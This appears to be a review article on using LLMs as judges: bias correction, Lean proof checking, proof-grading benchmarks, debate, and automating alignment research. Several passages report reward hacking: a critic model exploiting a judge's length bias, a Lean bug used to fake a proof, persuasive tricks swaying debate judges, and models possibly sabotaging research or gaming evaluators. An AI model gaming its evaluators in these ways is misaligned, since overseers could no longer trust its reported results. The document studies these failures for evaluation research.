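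The analysis is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term, which is useful when there are few labels. In one example, a researcher and a judge grade the same 100 answers, and the range for the difference between them excludes zero, so the judge is systematically harsher. A term that links graders to particular questions can help show whether disagreement is noise or a consistent pattern. Dubois and colleagues' worked examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't measure any real judge. An analyst also has to suspect a bias before adding a term for it.

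Other methods correct several groups of answers at once. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lets the error rates vary between types of output. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts how confident a judge is in its pairwise verdicts, for instance when one answer comes from the judge's own model family. This made the judge's predictions of human preferences more accurate, so it may help with individual verdicts as well as averages.

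Human labels can also correct a whole panel, such as the 14 overly agreeable judges in AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*. The judges assessed feedback that the same 14 models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and they caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With a specificity of 25% and a sensitivity of 96%, J would be 0.21, so a true difference of 10 points between two models would appear as about 2 points.

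The table shows the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback for different ways of combining the judges:

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 14.8% |
| Reject if at least 4 of the 14 judges object | 2.8% |
| Regression with five human-labeled datasets | 1.2% |

The regression estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity from the labeled datasets, each containing one model's feedback, and uses them to estimate the quality of another model's feedback. The result is impressive for such lenient judges, but it comes from one narrow task. People labeled the feedback of only six models, so calibrating on five leaves one to test each estimate. The method also assumes that the judges' error rates will be similar for a new model, so the estimate could still be wrong for a model like B. Labeling the five datasets took about 200 person-hours, or six to seven minutes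 for each piece of feedback. The rule that lets four judges reject an answer achieved most of the improvement with much less work, although a cutoff that suits this task may not suit another.

### What if the labels are wrong?

All these methods move a judge's score toward the human labels, which helps only if the labels are right. Suppose people pass all of model B's good answers but also pass 30% of its bad ones because the mistakes are persuasive. Their pass rate is 65%, the same as the judge's, so PPI makes no correction and leaves B's score 15 points above the true rate of 50%. More labels from the same people would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. An error rate of 30% isn't extreme, since Hosking and colleagues' raters did much worse on assertive text.

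Shared biases also make it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method that removes the effect of length from a judge's rankings. It helped on LLMBar, where the human labels don't favor longer answers. On SummEval's news summaries, human raters scored longer summaries higher, and the correction made the judge worse at finding the top-rated ones. The judge also did slightly worse on Nectar, which uses GPT-4's rankings as the truth. The longer answers may really have been better, or the judge and the reference ratings may both have overvalued length, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

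Human evaluators are also inconsistent. Feng and colleagues gave them the same consistency tests as their LLM judges. On complex tasks, about a third of the human verdicts were inconsistent when the order of the answers was swapped, a higher rate than the best models had. The comparisons are demanding, and graduate-level researchers spent an average of 10.4 minutes on each hard pair. If the inconsistency is random, collecting more labels for each answer should reduce it, but that makes labeling more expensive.

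Disagreement between experts can be a deeper problem because there may be no single correct label. Suppose 60% of qualified teachers would pass each of 100 essays. If one randomly chosen teacher grades each essay, about 60 will pass, but if a large panel decides each essay by majority vote, all 100 will pass. Both results accurately reflect the teachers' opinions, but the judge's target pass rate differs by 40 percentage points. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, and the choice of rule can affect the result more than the correction does. For essays like these, the share of experts who would pass each one would be more informative than a forced yes or no.

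Testing judges without labels doesn't solve these problems, because researchers still need labels they trust to learn whether a judge is right or which way it errs. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that some apparent measures of a judge's reliability also depend on which answers it graded.

A few careful labels are therefore often better than many quick ones. If quick graders make the mistake described above, an estimate based on 1,000 of their labels would still overrate model B by about 15 points. An estimate based on 100 labels from experts who check every claim would have a standard error of about 5 points, and combining those labels with the judge's scores would reduce it to a little over 4.

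## Can judges grade work that people cannot check?

Careful labels help only when experts can tell whether the work is right. Some work is too long or too difficult for them to check, and some has faults that appear only years later. In mathematics, a program can sometimes check the work instead.

### Proofs that a program checks

A proof checker is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, where every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects the proof if any step fails, so a model can't raise its score with confident wording or length.

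Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him about a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days in August 2026. Lean checked all 13 million lines of the proof, which would take a person 150 days to read at one line per second without sleep.

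The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had argued that a case held instead of computing it, and another agent found the counterexample. If both had missed the error, they would have wasted time trying to prove the lemma, but Lean would have rejected any proof.

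Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose someone accidentally wrote that no three *equal* positive integers satisfy Fermat's equation. Lean would accept the trivial proof. For the real theorem, people wrote the one-line goal, and a separate tool compared it with a reference version. Checking a statement is harder when it depends on many new definitions. In a chat on the Lean community forum (2025), a member of another AI formalization team said that people had "manually checked critical Lean statements". People still have to judge the statement and its definitions, but these are far shorter than the proof.

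The checker is also software and can have bugs. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes one in how Lean handles text. For the same input, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string and its compiled code gave a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean displayed its usual checkmarks. The bug was outside the kernel, the small core that checks proofs, and a list of the proof's assumptions revealed an extra axiom. Anthropic's checks would have caught the false proof, because its build fails if a proof uses any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. A developer who rewarded a model for checkmarks alone might end up training it to find such bugs.

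A valid proof can also be bad in other ways that Lean doesn't check. Claude reports that its proof isn't readable as mathematics, and that roughly two in five of the theorem statements in its files repeat a statement from another file word for word.

### How well do judges grade written proofs?

Most proofs are still in ordinary language, and grading them is much harder than grading short answers. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of grading at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). When given the correct short answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 1 of 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 525 right ones.

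To grade proofs, the same model received a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its average scores for 14 public models correlated with experts' at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. On 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87. But these averages cover 30 problems each, so they hide many mistakes on individual proofs. In a separate test, models sorted individual proofs into four categories without a reference solution. The best, OpenAI's o3, was right 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

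*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used the same collection of 1,000 graded proofs but gave judges the reference solution and looked only at whether each proof should pass. On a sample of 200, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts 85.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.68. The open model gpt-oss-120b did about as well for a hundredth of the cost. Grayzel cites another study in which cheap judges trailed by about 10% without a reference, so the reference may provide something that a weaker judge can't work out itself.

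Grayzel also combined three cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs:

| Rule | Good proofs passed | Passed proofs that experts had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three judges pass it | 91% | 26% |
| All three judges pass it | 78% | 14% |

Even when a pass required all the judges to agree, about one pass in seven was a mistake. About a third of these proofs were good, but most attempts at research problems fail. If only a tenth of the proofs were good and the judges' error rates stayed the same, we calculate that about 44% of the unanimous passes would be mistakes.

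Harder mathematics gives similar results. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading five models' proofs of 272 university-level problems. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best of seven judges overall, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts' (72% to their 68%), but this was partly because its mistakes offset each other, as it passed 40% of the flawed proofs and failed 12% of the good ones.

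The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalized using advanced theorems without deriving them. Its correlation with the experts hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.67, and the researchers conclude that better instructions have limited value. This is weak evidence, because the experts had graded with the original rubric. A judge that followed the stricter one perfectly might well have agreed with them less.

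*LemmaBench* (2026) asked experts to review 44 research-level proofs that an LLM judge had accepted. The experts confirmed between 67% and 83%, depending on the model that wrote the proofs. Experts aren't a perfect standard either. *GTBench* (2026) found that two experts agreed only moderately with each other on graph theory proofs, about as much as they agreed with its LLM judge.

### Checking the judge's criticisms

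A judge can give a proof the right score for the wrong reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this when they trained a judge, which they call a verifier, to grade proofs without reference solutions. Experts scored each training proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier listed the proof's faults and predicted the score, and its reward was

1 − |predicted score − expert score|

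A verifier that correctly gave a bad proof a score of 0 earned the full reward even if it had invented the fault it described. So experts also rated the verifier's written criticisms, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a verifier that invented a fault no longer earned the full reward.

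The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier that measured this quality had also supplied part of the verifier's reward, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly rather than writing better criticisms.

The meta-verifier can reject an invented fault but can't find faults that the verifier missed. To catch missed faults, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each proof. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reviews with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no run found a valid fault, the proof got full marks. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely.

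Repeated checks are effective when the verifier has some chance of detecting the fault. If each run independently has a 10% chance of detecting it, 64 runs will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time (0.9⁶⁴). But if the verifier can't recognize that kind of fault at all, repeating the check doesn't help.

The verifier then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. That model also had to review its own proofs, and it earned more for reporting a fault than for wrongly marking a proof correct. With many attempts and up to 64 checks per proof, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts graded these final proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier's grades. This result is the best evidence here that training against a judge can work without an answer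 key, at least when the faults are visible in the text and the developer keeps retraining the judge.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which also used repeated attempts and automatic grading, suggests treating any gap between the automatic grades and those of human experts as a possible sign of reward hacking.

### When do critiques and debate help a weaker judge?

A judge that is less capable than the model it grades can get help from another strong model. In the simplest method, one model answers, a second writes a critique pointing out faults, and the judge reads both. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in studies from 2022 and 2024, such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics also made up problems.

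In debate, a method researchers proposed in 2018, two models defend opposite answers, attack each other's arguments, and try to persuade the judge. Debate should favor the truth if false claims are harder than true ones to defend against a capable opponent. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer without an opponent.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate with debate than with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In several of these experiments, the debaters could quote from a passage hidden from the judge. Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too, so debate probably helped partly by supplying evidence. Forcing a consultant to argue for answers it would otherwise reject also made consultancy look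 worse than it might be in practice.

Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages by showing the judge the whole problem and not requiring any model to defend an answer it disagreed with. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1 over consultancy. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognizing correct solutions and one for recognizing incorrect ones.

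| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Visual logic puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Visual logic puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74%, 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | Programming | 68%, 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |

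The last two changes could be due to chance. A gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the difference, since the third and fourth pairs have almost the same gap. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can easily measure both conditions before relying on debate.

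Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. Accepting wrong answers is the kind of error that matters most in training. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit with less computation.

### Training the critic

A critic can also exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both solver and critic on competition math. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. In early runs, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favored length.

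Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, though the limit can also cut off useful explanations. With the limit, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with an answer key. With an even weaker judge, reward hacking came sooner, but adding a round in which the solver answered the critic compensated for this. So rebuttals may help more in training than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

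### Can debate help people?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading one debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group with a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

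The title is slightly overstated. The debate group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. We calculate that the percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups of that size, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, and the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The results suggest that debate can correct a wrong first impression, but they are weaker evidence that people can use it to judge unfamiliar claims reliably.

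Language models gained less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Discussion among judges, a different procedure, can make their verdicts worse. When Carro and colleagues had panels of identical models deliberate, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one. In panels of different models, a minority with the wrong answer gave in more often. *SLMJury* (2026) found that no panel of small judges outperformed its strongest member after discussion.

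Persuasive tricks also work in debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated emphasis on early information. These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) toward the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study was too small to show which devices worked.

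The experiment probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one LLM judge. Also, only one side used the device. If training taught both sides to use the same devices, the effects might cancel out, but the debate would be harder for the judge to follow.

### Research whose quality shows only later

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. People often can't judge whether this research is right as quickly as they can judge a mathematical proof. This matters because developers may soon want AI to do much of the research.

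In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic. The argument starts from how people evaluate different kinds of research. They can judge some work by whether it improves a number, such as a benchmark score. They can judge "normal science" by repeating its experiments and checking its mathematics. Conceptual work, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, has neither experiments to repeat nor mathematics to check, so people mostly have to think about whether it is right, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement.

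Carlsmith argues that much alignment research is normal science, so people should be able to evaluate it well enough to automate it. AI could then run a huge number of experiments on evaluation itself, for example to find out when debate works or how a model's behavior on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't. Those results would help people evaluate conceptual alignment research. The argument is weaker if models deliberately sabotage their research, in which case Carlsmith says people would need much stricter evaluation.

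A member of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team is more doubtful in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. Research that makes AI more capable gets fairly safe feedback, because even a vague idea can eventually be tested by whether it raises a benchmark score or a company's profits. The most direct test of an alignment method for superintelligent AI would be to build the AI and see whether it causes a catastrophe, which nobody can do safely. The safer tests are indirect. One is to have human evaluators rate the research, but models can learn to get better ratings without doing better research.

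Kenton and colleagues could tell that debate reduced reward hacking in their experiment because their math problems had an answer key. Debate is meant for tasks without one, and the experiment can't show that it works there. Carlsmith would test it on many kinds of checkable task and look for a pattern. Skeptics reply that the pattern may not hold for a much more capable model, and that we would find this out too late.

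Much depends on how suddenly AI improves. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can test a method on every new model and see it begin to fail while the stakes are still low. A sudden jump would give them less warning. The note lists the suddenness of progress as a possible source of disagreement, and one reader argues in a comment that AI has so far improved rapidly but continuously.

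Using more AI reviewers wouldn't solve the problem, because models tend to make the same mistakes, as Goel and colleagues found. A conceptual argument about alignment can't be checked by a proof checker like Lean, so a mistake that every reviewer finds plausible could go undetected.

Dividing the work among human experts has a similar weakness. Another reader of the note suggests that a mathematician could vouch for the proofs and engineers for the design, but this reader "wouldn't bet the world on it". Each expert could be right about one part while the whole argument depends on an assumption that nobody was asked to check.
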